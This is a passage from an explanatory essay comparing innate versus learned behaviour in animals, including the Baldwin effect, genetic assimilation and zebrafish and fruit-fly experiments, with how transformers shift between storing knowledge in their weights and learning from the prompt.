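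Cannell estimates that 99.999% of the information in an adult human mind is cultural. This figure doesn't show which of the two views is right, because the amount of information that comes from the genome is a different measure from the share of behaviour that works at birth. By the calculation above, the genome holds less than 0.001% of the information needed to list a human brain's connections. The same would be true of a newborn with an equally large brain, whatever it could already do.

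The two writers also have different animals in mind. When a commenter objected that many newborn mammals can already perform complex behaviour, Cannell replied that small, short-lived animals gain less from learning and so rely more on innate circuits, many of them in the brainstem. He added that rabbits depend on the cortex for movement much less than large primates do. Zador suggests that the cortex may consist of many copies of one basic circuit. They therefore disagree more about how much task-specific wiring a mammal's cortex has before experience than about spiders.

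### Newborn animals as a test

Cannell points out that finding behaviours an animal cannot learn would not settle the matter, because a general learner can also lack time or capacity. An animal's first attempt at a task, made without relevant experience, would be better evidence. Success would support Zador if it depends on detailed circuits suited to that task. If newborns have only crude biases, and the detailed circuits appear wherever the right data arrives, this supports Cannell.

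Precocial animals, which can move and feed soon after birth or hatching, suit such tests because researchers can control nearly everything they experience. In human babies, an ability that appears after a few months could come from learning or from an innate system that has just matured. Versace and Vallortigara report that newly hatched chicks prefer objects that start moving by themselves to objects that move only after something hits them. They report that chicks also prefer harmonious pairs of notes to dissonant ones. These preferences are innate, but a few simple circuits might be enough to produce them, so the findings fit both views.

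Six-day-old zebrafish larvae turn and swim in the direction their surroundings appear to move, which holds them in place in a stream. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) raised larvae in complete darkness. On the larvae's first trial in the light, 94% of their turns were in the correct direction. Across all trials, 95% were correct, compared with 97% for larvae raised normally.

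The researchers kept other larvae under an anaesthetic from 36 hours after fertilisation until the test. The drug blocked the electrical spikes that neurons use to signal, so these fish had neither experience nor the spontaneous brain activity that usually precedes it. Right after the anaesthetic ended, only 55% of their turns were correct. This rose to 75% within about two hours, 89% after six hours and 93% after a day.

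Brain imaging suggests that the fish were recovering from the drug during those hours rather than learning. Their neurons had their normal direction preferences as soon as they became active. If the fish had been learning, the neurons should have responded to any movement at first and only later come to prefer one direction.

This is strong evidence for detailed innate wiring, but only for one behaviour. The anaesthetised fish never swam more than half as often as normal ones, and their neurons could still exchange chemical signals. Other skills need experience. *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum* cites evidence that a period in darkness lastingly impairs larvae's ability to hunt. *Adaptive rewiring* argues that known growth rules cannot produce functional circuits on their own, and that spontaneous activity shapes circuits before birth. Even if that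 is right for other circuits, the knowledge would still be innate, because the activity comes from within the animal.

Fish have no neocortex, so the experiment does not test the part of the brain that matters most to Cannell. The evidence from mammals is mixed. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert interpret the rewired ferrets as a case of one sense taking over a region that had lost its normal input, which shows what the cortex can become but not how it usually develops. They also note that when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed both of a kitten's eyes shut before the eyes had ever opened, its visual cortex still developed fairly normally. Zador is probably right about most of what young animals do, but it is still unclear whether the human cortex is general-purpose.

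Computer models offer another test. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* argues that researchers can use artificial networks to find out which learning algorithms are sufficient for a task. If a general learner with the same experience as a young animal developed the same ability, that ability would not have to be innate, although the animal might still have inherited it.

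### Building in an evaluation instead of a behaviour

A genome can also save information by building in an evaluation, such as a bird's liking for sugar, and leaving the animal to learn the behaviour. Experience can change the evaluation too, and Cannell gives the example of adults who come to enjoy coffee. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that at least one such evaluation has to be innate, because an animal can learn a new one only by using another to guide the learning.

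One simulation tested when an inherited evaluation helps. Its agents lived in worlds with 16 possible states, each worth −1, 0 or +1 to the agent's fitness, and chose between four actions that led to other states. Agents without learning had one evolved network that chose actions. Learning agents had a second evolved network, the evaluator, which stayed the same throughout life. After each action, the evaluator rated the new state, and the agent became more likely to repeat the action if the rating was favourable and less likely if it was not. The agents never received the true fitness values, so learning could help only if evolution had produced a good evaluator.

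The scores below are average fitness per action after 200 generations, for learning agents that went through all the states 500 times. Higher difficulty values mean that similar states differ more in fitness, or that choosing the right action matters more:

| World | Difficulty of judging states | Difficulty of choosing actions | Score without learning | Score with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
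| Count-flip | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Only the difference in small-world was statistically significant. The agents saw each state as a four-digit binary number, and in small-world the good states were those ending in 00, so an evaluator could ignore the first two digits. Choosing an action was harder because the effects of actions followed a different pattern. In the other worlds, states were harder to judge, so a good evaluator was harder to evolve. The learning agents also lost points while they practised.

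Three small worlds are too few to establish a general rule, and the results also depended on the agent's design. Agents that learned to predict the evaluator's judgement of each action, and chose the action with the best prediction, did not benefit significantly from learning, even in small-world.

Agents that inherited an evaluation still benefited from inheriting behaviour. When Batali and Grundy gave each newborn agent of the first design a random action network, evaluators of about the same quality evolved, but the agents scored significantly lower. When newborns could inherit the action networks their parents were born with, much of what early generations had to learn became innate in later ones.

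## How learned behaviour becomes innate, and when learning prevents it

Natural selection can produce the shift from learned to innate behaviour seen in Batali and Grundy's simulation without any transfer from experience to genes. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin explained how in 1896, and the process is now known as the Baldwin effect. Its result resembles that of the theory associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, in which habits that parents acquire become instincts in their descendants.

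Baldwin wanted to explain how complex instincts evolve. Natural selection has to build them in small steps, but part of an instinct often seems useless. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, divides Baldwin's answer into two parts. The first is that learning can make up for what a partial instinct lacks. Suppose a bird needs three actions to open a seed. A bird born with two of them gets nothing if it can't learn, but one that can learn may find the third by trial and error. Selection can then favour birds born with two actions over birds born with one or none.

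Second, learning takes time and leads to mistakes, so a bird born with all three actions does better still. If the seeds stay the same for long enough, the genes for all three actions spread and practice becomes unnecessary. The first step happens because learning is useful, but the second depends on these drawbacks, so a skill that can be learned quickly and with few mistakes may never become innate.

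### One correct setting in a million

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested the idea in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. The network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly, so getting 19 right is no better than getting none right.

Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms, or alleles. A "right" allele sets the connection correctly from birth, a "wrong" allele sets it incorrectly for life, and a "learnable" allele leaves it to experience. In the first generation of 1,000 organisms, each gene has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being learnable.

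During its life, an organism gets up to 1,000 learning trials. On each one it sets all its learnable connections at random, and if the whole network happens to be correct, it keeps that setting. Its fitness is

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000,

where i is the number of trials it needed. An organism born with the correct network scores 20, one that finds it after 500 trials scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Each offspring takes the first part of its sequence of genes from one parent and the rest from the other, and inherits nothing that either parent learned.

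A single wrong allele makes success impossible. The chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so only about three organisms in the first generation can succeed at all. These three have about 13 learnable connections each, which gives 8,192 possible settings, so even they will probably fail. But organisms with fewer learnable connections do much better, according to the expected fitness values in Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*:

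| Learnable connections (the rest are right) | Chance of success within 1,000 trials | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | Correct from birth | 20 |

Learning raises the fitness of genotypes close to the best one, so selection can favour gradual improvements even where only the best genotype would otherwise have an advantage. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the wrong alleles soon disappeared, and after 50 generations about 55% of alleles were right and 45% were learnable. Turney estimates that an average organism at that point, with 11 right and nine learnable connections, had an expected fitness of about 11.6.

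When Hinton and Nowlan removed learning, evolution never found the solution. With only right and wrong alleles there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible networks, and 50 generations of 1,000 organisms can test at most 50,000 of them. Every network except the correct one scores 1, so selection cannot favour any network until the correct one appears. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that one learning trial can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing a whole new organism, and that it uses far fewer resources.

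The organisms need to recognise the correct network when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, which fits Batali and Grundy's argument that at least one evaluation must be innate.

### Why some connections stay learnable

Hinton and Nowlan explain that some learnable alleles remain because they reduce fitness very little. An organism with one learnable connection needs two trials on average to set it, so replacing that allele with the right one raises the organism's fitness by only 0.2%.

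Harvey found that chance can also keep alleles learnable. Within about ten generations of the first success, at least half of the population's genes typically came from the organism that had succeeded. Any learnable alleles in that organism spread along with its right ones. Selection was then so weak that genetic drift, the random variation in which organisms reproduce, could carry a learnable allele through the whole population. Harvey ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations, and in 19 of the runs at least one connection had become learnable in every organism. Between 6% and 20% of all alleles were still learnable at the end. He could not explain why Hinton and Nowlan's figure was as high as 45%.

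Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the original simulation showed only the first step, in which selection favours learning. To test the second step, in which learned behaviour becomes innate, they ran the simulation many times, each time until every organism had the same genes. The fully innate solution took over in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning it would take over in about one run in ten million.

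The size of this advantage depends heavily on the starting population. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014), half of the alleles began right and half wrong, and a population without learning reached the innate solution in 14 of 100 runs. An organism with the correct network has 20 times the normal fitness, and about one in 19 of its offspring inherits the whole combination. It therefore has 20/19 correct offspring on average, just enough for the combination to spread. Hinton and Nowlan had claimed that such a population could not keep the combination even if it found it, because mating would break it up. Fontanari and Santos even found that learning lowers the chance of an innate solution if learnable alleles are rare at the start.

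Learning that works too well can also make a skill less likely to become innate. By Fontanari and Santos's formula, the innate solution is most likely to take over when organisms get about 250 trials. With far fewer, hardly any organism succeeds. With many more, organisms that still have several learnable connections do almost as well as those born correct. Yet when the researchers let the number of trials evolve, selection favoured organisms with more of them, because the fitness formula penalises each trial less when the limit is higher. More trials can therefore benefit an individual learner while making its descendants less likely to be born with the skill.

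Hinton and Nowlan accept that the effect matters only where evolution would have trouble finding a solution without learning. If evolution can solve real problems through a series of small improvements, the effect is of little interest to biologists. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) finds a similar effect when organisms cooperate, so learning is not the only thing that can make an incomplete set of genes valuable.

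Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, add that learning and evolution change the same 20 switches in this model, so any setting an organism learns is only a few genetic changes away. In most animals, though, the genetic change that would replace a learned skill may be nothing like the change in the brain that produced it. Nolfi and Floreano cite simulations by Giles Mayley in which learned traits became innate more readily when genetic and learned changes corresponded closely, and when learning reduced fitness more.

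But learning can help evolution even when agents learn a different task from the one they are selected for. Nolfi and Floreano describe simulated animals that were selected for finding food but learned during life to predict what they would sense next. Over the generations, these populations became better at finding food than populations that didn't learn, and improved faster, although offspring never inherited the learned connection strengths.

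### Waddington's heat-shocked flies

Conrad Waddington tested the second step in living animals, but with a physical trait instead of a learned behaviour. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he reports exposing fruit fly pupae from a wild Edinburgh strain to 40 °C for four hours. About 34% of the adults had a gap in a small vein that crosses the wing, or lacked the vein. No fly from this strain had the defect without the heat shock.

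Waddington bred only from the flies that responded, and gave their offspring a heat shock too. By generation 20, more than 97% responded. Some of the increase probably came from improving the timing of the heat shock in generation 5. But in a second line, where he bred only from flies whose wings stayed normal, the share that responded fell below 7% by generation 16, then partly recovered.

In each generation of the first line, he also left some pupae untreated. These all developed normal wings until generation 14, when a few had the defect. By breeding from untreated flies with the defect, he produced lines in which 67% to 95% had it at the ordinary temperature of 25 °C. Waddington called this change, in which a response that had required heat came to appear without it, genetic assimilation. Transformers can go through a comparable shift during training, from using the prompt to relying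 on their weights.

He proposed that many genes contribute to the defect, which appears only when their combined effect reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100, flies in the original strain score between 40 and 80, and heat adds 30. When heated, flies that score at least 70 develop the defect. Breeding from those flies raises the scores of their descendants until some reach 100 without heat. Without heat, all the original flies have normal wings, so a breeder couldn't tell which ones to select.

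Waddington thought that the strain already contained all the genetic variation needed. New mutations seemed unlikely because the change was fast and involved several genes. According to Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated this type of experiment with modern sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive the process. Other repetitions traced the change mainly to variants already present in the founding flies. Either source of variation is compatible with assimilation, because selection spreads the variants in both cases.

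The experiment shows that selection can make an environmentally induced trait innate within a few dozen generations, but not how often this happens in nature. The wing defect had no known benefit, and Waddington chose which flies would breed. In 2014, Santos and colleagues still found no clear empirical evidence of the full Baldwin effect, in which a useful response first helps a population to survive and then becomes innate.

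### When learning hides genetic differences

Learning can also slow the evolution of innate behaviour. Suppose two animals each make 100 choices in a lifetime. One is born with a response that is right 60% of the time, and the other with one that is right 90% of the time. If both can learn to be right 95% of the time, the difference between them matters much less:

| | Right choices, born at 60% | Right choices, born at 90% | Advantage of the better innate response |
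|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 60 | 90 | 50% |
| Learning takes 50 choices | 77.5 | 92.5 | 19% |
| Learning takes 10 choices | 91.5 | 94.5 | 3% |

When learning is fast, selection can barely act on the genetic difference. This is probably why, in Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, the foragers' innate predictions stopped following the environment once the animals could learn well. It also explains why, in Mayley's simulations, learned behaviour was more likely to become innate when learning carried a fitness penalty.

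Hinton and Nowlan found the opposite because nearly all their organisms had the same fitness without learning, and learning created differences that selection could act on. On a smooth hill, selection favours a slightly better response over a bad one even without learning. Let fitness be exp(−d²/2V), where d is the distance of an innate response from the ideal and V sets the width of the hill. If V is 4, an animal at distance 2 has 87% higher fitness than one at distance 3. If learning makes a poor innate response less harmful and so raises V to 16, the advantage falls to 17%.

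Mery summarises two of the geneticists' models, by Anderson (1995) and Ancel (2000), which make more general assumptions about fitness than Hinton and Nowlan did. Both also suggest that learning speeds up evolution only under very restricted conditions. The outcome should depend on how much the demands of learning reduce an animal's fitness and on how the animal's genes translate into its behaviour.

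### Flies that learned where the answer never changed

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, found both effects in one experiment. They gave flies the same choice between orange and pineapple as in their study of flies that evolved to learn in a variable environment, but this time the right fruit never changed. They bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. For half of the populations in each group, the wrong fruit at first contained quinine, as before, so the flies could learn to avoid it. The other half could rely only on their innate preference.

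In Mery's experiment, learning slowed the evolution of an innate preference for orange but sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. At the start, flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple. After 23 generations, Mery tested flies without quinine to measure their innate preference alone. Where orange was the right fruit, populations that had evolved without quinine laid 72% of their eggs on it, while those that could learn laid a smaller share. Where pineapple was the right fruit, the share laid on pineapple had risen to only 47% in populations that had evolved without quinine, but to about 55% in those that could learn.

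Mery proposes that this depends on the population's initial preference. A fly with a strong preference for the wrong fruit will rarely try the right one, and may need many bad experiences before its preference changes. A fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. Learning should therefore change behaviour most in flies without a clear preference. For example, suppose three flies would lay 90%, 50% and 10% of their eggs on the wrong fruit without learning, and learning reduces these shares to 85%, 20% and 5%. The gap between the first two flies grows from 40 points to 65, which strengthens selection against the worst preference. Further evolution towards the right fruit slows, because the gap between the second and third flies shrinks from 40 points to 15.

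This fits the direction of both results, since the flies started with a slight preference for orange. But it doesn't explain why, without learning, the pineapple populations hardly changed while the orange ones changed a lot. Another possible explanation is that flies like to lay eggs where others have. A few flies with an innate preference for pineapple might then have followed the majority to orange, so selection couldn't act on their preference until learning drew the whole population towards pineapple. Mery also considered whether quinine harmed the eggs of flies that touched it, which would itself select for avoiding the bitter fruit, but that would not explain why learning slowed the change in the orange populations.

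At generation 46, the pineapple groups still differed clearly, but the difference between the orange groups was no longer statistically significant. By then the insecticide poisoning had killed 14 of the 39 populations. The pineapple result is therefore the better evidence, and it comes about as close as any experiment discussed here to showing the Baldwin effect in behaviour.

The populations with quinine also evolved to learn better, which the certainty and reliability rule does not predict. The rule assumes that a perfect fixed response is available, but even a preference of 72% left more than a quarter of these flies' eggs on the wrong fruit, so learning still helped. An earlier model by Daniel Papaj predicts that this advantage will disappear once the innate preference approaches 100%. For reasons that remain unexplained, the flies from the pineapple populations responded strongly when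 Mery trained them to avoid pineapple, but only briefly when he trained them to avoid orange, as their ancestors had learned to do in every generation.

### An innate starting point that no one learns

In all these cases, learning affects how fast evolution reaches a response that individuals could also learn. Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019) found in *How learning can change the course of evolution* that learning can also change what evolves. Their simulated agents search a grid for two types of food, and the more abundant type alternates with the seasons. Each agent has a skill between 0 and 1. An agent at either extreme always succeeds with one food and never with the other, while an agent in the middle has a low chance with both. Each agent's genes set its skill at birth.

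Agents that couldn't learn evolved into two groups of specialists, one for each food. Other agents got better at gathering a food each time they succeeded, so they specialised in whatever was abundant that season. When the seasons were short, these learners evolved genes for a skill about midway between the two specialisms. Their generalism was innate rather than learned, because experience always moved them towards one of the extremes.

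A simple formula in the same work shows why. Let a be the skill at birth, δ the distance that learning can move it in either direction, and π the share of the first food over the whole cycle. Ignoring the cost of learning, fitness is

W = π × min(1, a + δ)^q + (1 − π) × min(1, 1 − a + δ)^q,

where "min" means the smaller of the two values, because skill cannot go above 1. If q is greater than 1, specialists gather more food than generalists. With equal amounts of both foods and q = 2, the results are:

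| Distance that learning can move the skill | Born a full specialist (a = 1) | Born partly specialised (a = 0.75) | Born a generalist (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.50** | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | **0.63** | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 | **1.00** |

An agent that can't learn should be born a specialist. If learning can move an agent halfway across the range between two opposite specialisms, it should be born a generalist, in the middle, because it can then reach either extreme. Being a generalist is useless for gathering food, but it is the best starting point for learning. Aguilar and colleagues call this the Baldwin veering effect.

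The effect depends on how fast agents learn compared with how long a season lasts. When seasons were long, the genes followed the learned response and specialised in the season's food, as in the ordinary Baldwin effect. The agents' inherited skill adapted faster if they could learn where to move and when to eat, but more slowly if they could also learn the skill itself. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, an earlier version of the work, Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017) attribute the slowdown to the hiding effect, in which an inherited skill matters less to an agent that can change it by learning. Learning can therefore slow the evolution of the trait being learned while speeding up the evolution of another.

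## What transformers store in their weights and what they learn from the prompt

A transformer can go through something like genetic assimilation within a single training run. Early in training it may answer from the examples in its prompt, and much later it may give the same answers from its weights, regardless of the prompt. When a fly should learn depends on how stable its environment is and how reliable its cues are. Ku and colleagues tested whether the same two factors determine which strategy a transformer ends up using.

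### Two tasks with adjustable predictability

The first task is to predict the height of a wave. Each prompt gives ten points on the wave A × sin(x + φ), where A sets its height and φ shifts it sideways, and the network has to predict the height at one more value of x. To make the cues less reliable, the researchers added random noise to the ten points. They set stability with a number α between 0 and 1. At each training step, A and φ change by the rule

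new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × random value.

At α = 0, the wave at each step is unrelated to the earlier ones. At α = 1, the wave never changes, so the network can store it in its weights and ignore the prompt.

Raising the stability α slows change, but it also makes the waves more alike because the rule averages over more random values. At α = 0.8, A and φ vary only a third as much as at α = 0, so a network could do fairly well by storing one average wave.

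The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of 1,623 characters has a true label, 0 or 1, and the network has to label a query image. The prompt shows two labelled images, one of them of the same character as the query, so the network can either copy that image's label or recall a label from its weights. Labels in the prompt are correct with probability ρ, which ranges from 50% to 100%. At 50% they are useless. At each training step, every character keeps its true label with probability γ. Stability is again α, which here equals 2γ − 1. At α = 0.95, about 2.5% of the labels switch at every step.

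For each of the two tasks, Ku and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps at every combination of 11 levels of stability and 12 levels of cue reliability. They added nine settings for a later test and ran every setting three times, for a total of 819 training runs.

To find out which strategy a network relied on, they gave it prompts that conflicted with its current training environment. They then measured how far its answer was from the one the prompt implied (E_prompt) and from the one the training environment implied (E_weights). The preference score is

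S = E_weights / (E_prompt + E_weights).

A network that follows the prompt scores close to 1, and one that ignores it scores close to 0.

### When the answers moved into the weights

The networks stored stable tasks in their weights and solved volatile tasks from the prompt if the cues were reliable. In the wave task, the score for learning from the prompt fell steeply as stability rose. In the character task, stability had little effect below about 0.95, where the reliability of the labels in the prompt mattered most. Above 0.95, the score fell sharply.

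Arithmetic helps explain why stability had to be so high. Each training step contains 128 queries, so each character is the query about once every 13 steps. At α = 0.95, a label from 13 steps ago is still right only 76% of the time, so even a network that memorised every label at first sight would do worse than one that copied labels from 90% reliable prompts. At α = 0.999, a label from 13 steps ago is right 99% of the time, and memorising can do better. The certainty and reliability rule applies here too, with the accuracy of the weights in place of the accuracy of a fixed response.

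The one exception was that when the labels in the prompt were always correct, the networks kept using them even if no label ever changed. Biologists would expect an animal to lose its plasticity in such a stable world, because plasticity has drawbacks. Ku and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may take a transformer very few resources to maintain, or that 1,623 labels may be too hard to memorise. Both strategies are equally accurate in this case, so the network can end up using whichever is easier to learn.

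The difficulty of acquiring a strategy was measured by adding up a network's errors over the whole of training, so a strategy learned quickly had a low score. Each strategy was measured in an environment that strongly favoured it. In-context learning was easier to acquire for the characters, because the network only has to match two images. In-weights learning was easier to acquire for the waves, because storing one wave is simpler than learning to fit a curve to ten points. The networks tended to adopt the easier strategy first, even where they later abandoned it.

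To test this explanation, the researchers cut the number of characters from 1,623 to as few as 100, with α at 0.999 and ρ at 95%. A network needs about 13,000 random queries to see each of 1,623 characters at least once, but only about 520 to see each of 100. With the smaller set, networks started by using their weights:

| Task | Stability and cues | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
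| 1,623 characters | Labels never change, cues useful but imperfect | Prompt | Weights |
| 1,623 characters | Labels never change, cues perfect | Prompt | Prompt |
| 1,623 characters | α = 0.999, cues 95% reliable | Prompt | Prompt |
| 100 characters | α = 0.999, cues 95% reliable | Weights | Prompt |
| Waves | α = 0.8, cues reliable | Weights | Prompt |

This is good evidence that how hard each strategy is to learn decides which comes first. It is weaker evidence about the exception, because neither the labels nor the cues were perfect in this test, and the smaller set of characters did not change the final strategy. The final strategy is puzzling because, with 100 characters, each one is a query at nearly every step, so weights that kept up with the labels would be right more often than the prompt. The training schedule may be responsible. The weight updates shrink after the first 1,000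 steps, and a label learned 1,000 steps ago is right only 68% of the time, so weights that change too slowly would eventually be less reliable than the prompt.

### Why in-context learning appears and fades

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already found that training data can produce in-context learning without any change to the network. They also used Omniglot, but kept the labels fixed during training, so the networks could always memorise them. They then tested the networks on unseen characters, with new labels given only in the prompt.

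In-context learning was stronger when the query's character appeared several times in the prompt, when there were more characters, and when each character could have several labels. Natural language has similar properties. A rare name that appears once in an article will probably appear again, and its meaning may depend on the article. In most of the experiments, networks that were good at learning from the prompt were poor at memorising labels in their weights, and vice versa. But if a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in natural language, a single network could memorise the common ones and use the prompt for new ones.

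Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million and found that in-context learning emerged and then disappeared, even though the training error kept falling and every training prompt contained the information needed to answer. Making the network deeper did not prevent the disappearance. Adding more characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) seemed to stop it.

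Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain the rise of in-context learning as a race. In their model, one part of the network memorises labels while another learns to find the example in the prompt that matches the query and copy its label. Both parts learn from whatever error remains, so if memorising finishes first, the other part has hardly any error left to learn from.

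The time needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K^0.7, and the time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to N, the number of examples in the prompt. The network should therefore learn to copy rather than memorise once K exceeds a threshold proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the length of the prompt raises the threshold about 2.7-fold. With 100 examples the threshold was about 10,000 items, although the network had room to memorise 50,000, so learning speed set the threshold rather than capacity. Near the threshold, the network memorised in some runs and learned to copy in others, with few results in between. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit-playing networks split in a similar way near the boundary between exploring and never exploring.

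Once the network can copy, little error remains, so memorising slows dramatically but doesn't stop. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning then fades if training penalises large weights in the copying part, because those weights shrink once the memorised labels make them unnecessary. In the 2023 result, a penalty preserved in-context learning, but that penalty applied to the whole network and so probably made memorising harder too.

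The two parts of the network may also be less separate than this model assumes. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that when in-context learning faded in a two-layer transformer, a hybrid strategy replaced it. The network recalled a character's label from its weights, but could give it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two characters in a prompt, networks gave the swapped label early in training and the original one late in training.

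Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, but the first layer's role changed. Sharing the second layer helped in-context learning appear. Networks that could solve their training task only from the prompt made little progress for a long time, but they learned quickly if they were given a second layer from a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. In-context learning also lasted when the prompt included the same image as the query instead of a different drawing of the same character. Copying was then as accurate as the hybrid strategy and faster to learn, which fits the exception Ku and colleagues found with perfect cues.

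Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same sequence as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one of their tasks, the prompt is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network predicts the next ball. It can memorise the contents of all D urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can simply count the colours so far. Memorising gives better predictions for the training urns but fails on a new urn, and it is a more complex strategy because it has to include a description of every urn. In simplified notation, the log odds that the network memorises are

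c × T^(1 − a) × ΔL − ΔK.

T is the amount of training, ΔL is how much memorising reduces the error, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is than counting colours. The constants c and a describe how quickly the network learns. At first T is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network counts colours. With enough training, the first term becomes larger and the network switches to memorising. Adding urns makes memorising more complex and usually less advantageous, so in-context learning lasts longer. If a is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL makes in-context learning last four times as long. With only three fitted constants, the full formula closely predicted what transformers did in three different tasks.

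These accounts agree that in-context learning appears when a network can learn it sooner than it can memorise the answers. It fades when further training makes answers stored in the weights at least as accurate and the two strategies compete within the network. More varied training data slows memorising and so delays this fading. The accounts disagree about what makes memorising slow and how much of the network the strategies share. Ku and colleagues' wave task shows that in-context learning can appear after memorisation if it is harder to learn.

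Whether in-context learning always fades may depend on capacity. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports two thresholds in the variety of the training data. Below the first, the network memorises. Between the two, it learns to generalise from the prompt and later switches to memorising. Above the second, the evidence suggests that it can no longer represent all the tasks in its weights, and it generalises from the prompt indefinitely. Learning speed sets the first threshold and capacity sets the second, so capacity can affect whether in-context learning lasts even if Nguyen and Reddy are right about why it appears.

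### A comparison with human learning

People also seem to learn in two ways. If a simple rule separates two categories, such as short and long lines, they learn better when all the examples of one category come before those of the other. But mixing the examples works better if the categories depend on a combination of length and angle. Psychologists often explain this difference by proposing two separate learning systems.

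Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, reproduced both patterns in one network. They first trained it on many tasks with simple rules, then gave it new ones. If the new task had a simple rule, the network learned it from the examples in its prompt, and learned it better when they came in blocks. If the categories depended on both features, in-context learning did poorly, and the resulting errors changed the weights. Learning through weight changes worked better with mixed examples, because a long block of one category caused catastrophic forgetting of the other.

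When the network learned successfully from the prompt, its weights thus had little left to learn. Russin and colleagues point to a similar trade-off in people, who use working memory to pick up rules quickly but then retain them less well. The network benefited from blocks because the researchers had trained it on examples in blocks, so it doesn't explain why people benefit from them.

### From small networks to language models

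Some of the knowledge in a language model's training data is more stable than the rest. Grammar, for example, hardly changes from one document to the next, whereas characters' names differ between stories. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a transformer that stores in its weights which symbols usually follow which, and infers from the prompt how much each earlier symbol matters. This split is more realistic than a choice between solving the whole task from the weights and solving it all from the prompt, since no model can memorise every long sequence of words.

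The mix of training data also affects how larger models use their prompts. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) continued training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters for another billion tokens (word fragments). With ordinary text, the model gave the exact answer 1.3% of the time on a test of how it used its context, and mostly copied instead. Replacing 3% of the documents with synthetic ones raised this to 99.4%, but the comparison does not show which property of the documents was responsible. The synthetic text in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) comes closer to Ku and colleagues' volatile tasks with reliable cues. Each document assigns values to names and refers back to them later, so predicting the text depends mainly on the document and very little on memory.

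Models in use show a similar pattern when the prompt contradicts what they know. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites evidence that language models rely on their weights for facts they are confident about and on the prompt for unfamiliar items. Well-known facts are usually repeated consistently across many training documents, and the small networks also relied on their weights under that condition.

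In-context learning will probably fade much more slowly in a language model than in the small experiments, if it fades at all. The small networks trained on the same few thousand characters again and again, while a language model's training text keeps introducing new names and topics. The 2023 study's warning applies mainly to developers who train small models for an unusually long time, sometimes on repeated data.

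### What goes out of date after training

A deployed model's innate knowledge is whatever its weights store, and this usually doesn't change after training ends. The weights then contain no information about later events and have old versions of facts that have changed, such as prices or who holds public office. They also contain nothing from a company's private files or from the model's own work for a particular user.

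How much this matters depends on the fact. Suppose a public office changes hands with a probability of 20% each year. Two years after training, the model's answer is still right about 64% of the time, so a web page that is right 95% of the time is a better source. But if the model is 99% accurate on the capitals of countries, following the same page would make it worse. Developers have several ways to bring in newer knowledge:

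| Method | How it updates the model's knowledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches current documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt | The search can miss the right passage or return a wrong one |
| Long prompt | Includes whole documents or a long history of the work | The model has to process it all, and can overlook parts of it |
| Stored memory | Saves notes or solutions and adds them to later prompts | Old notes can be wrong or irrelevant |
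| Fine-tuning | Trains the weights on new material from time to time | New training can damage older knowledge |
| Continual weight updates | Trains the weights on new experience while the model is in use | The same damage can build up with every update |

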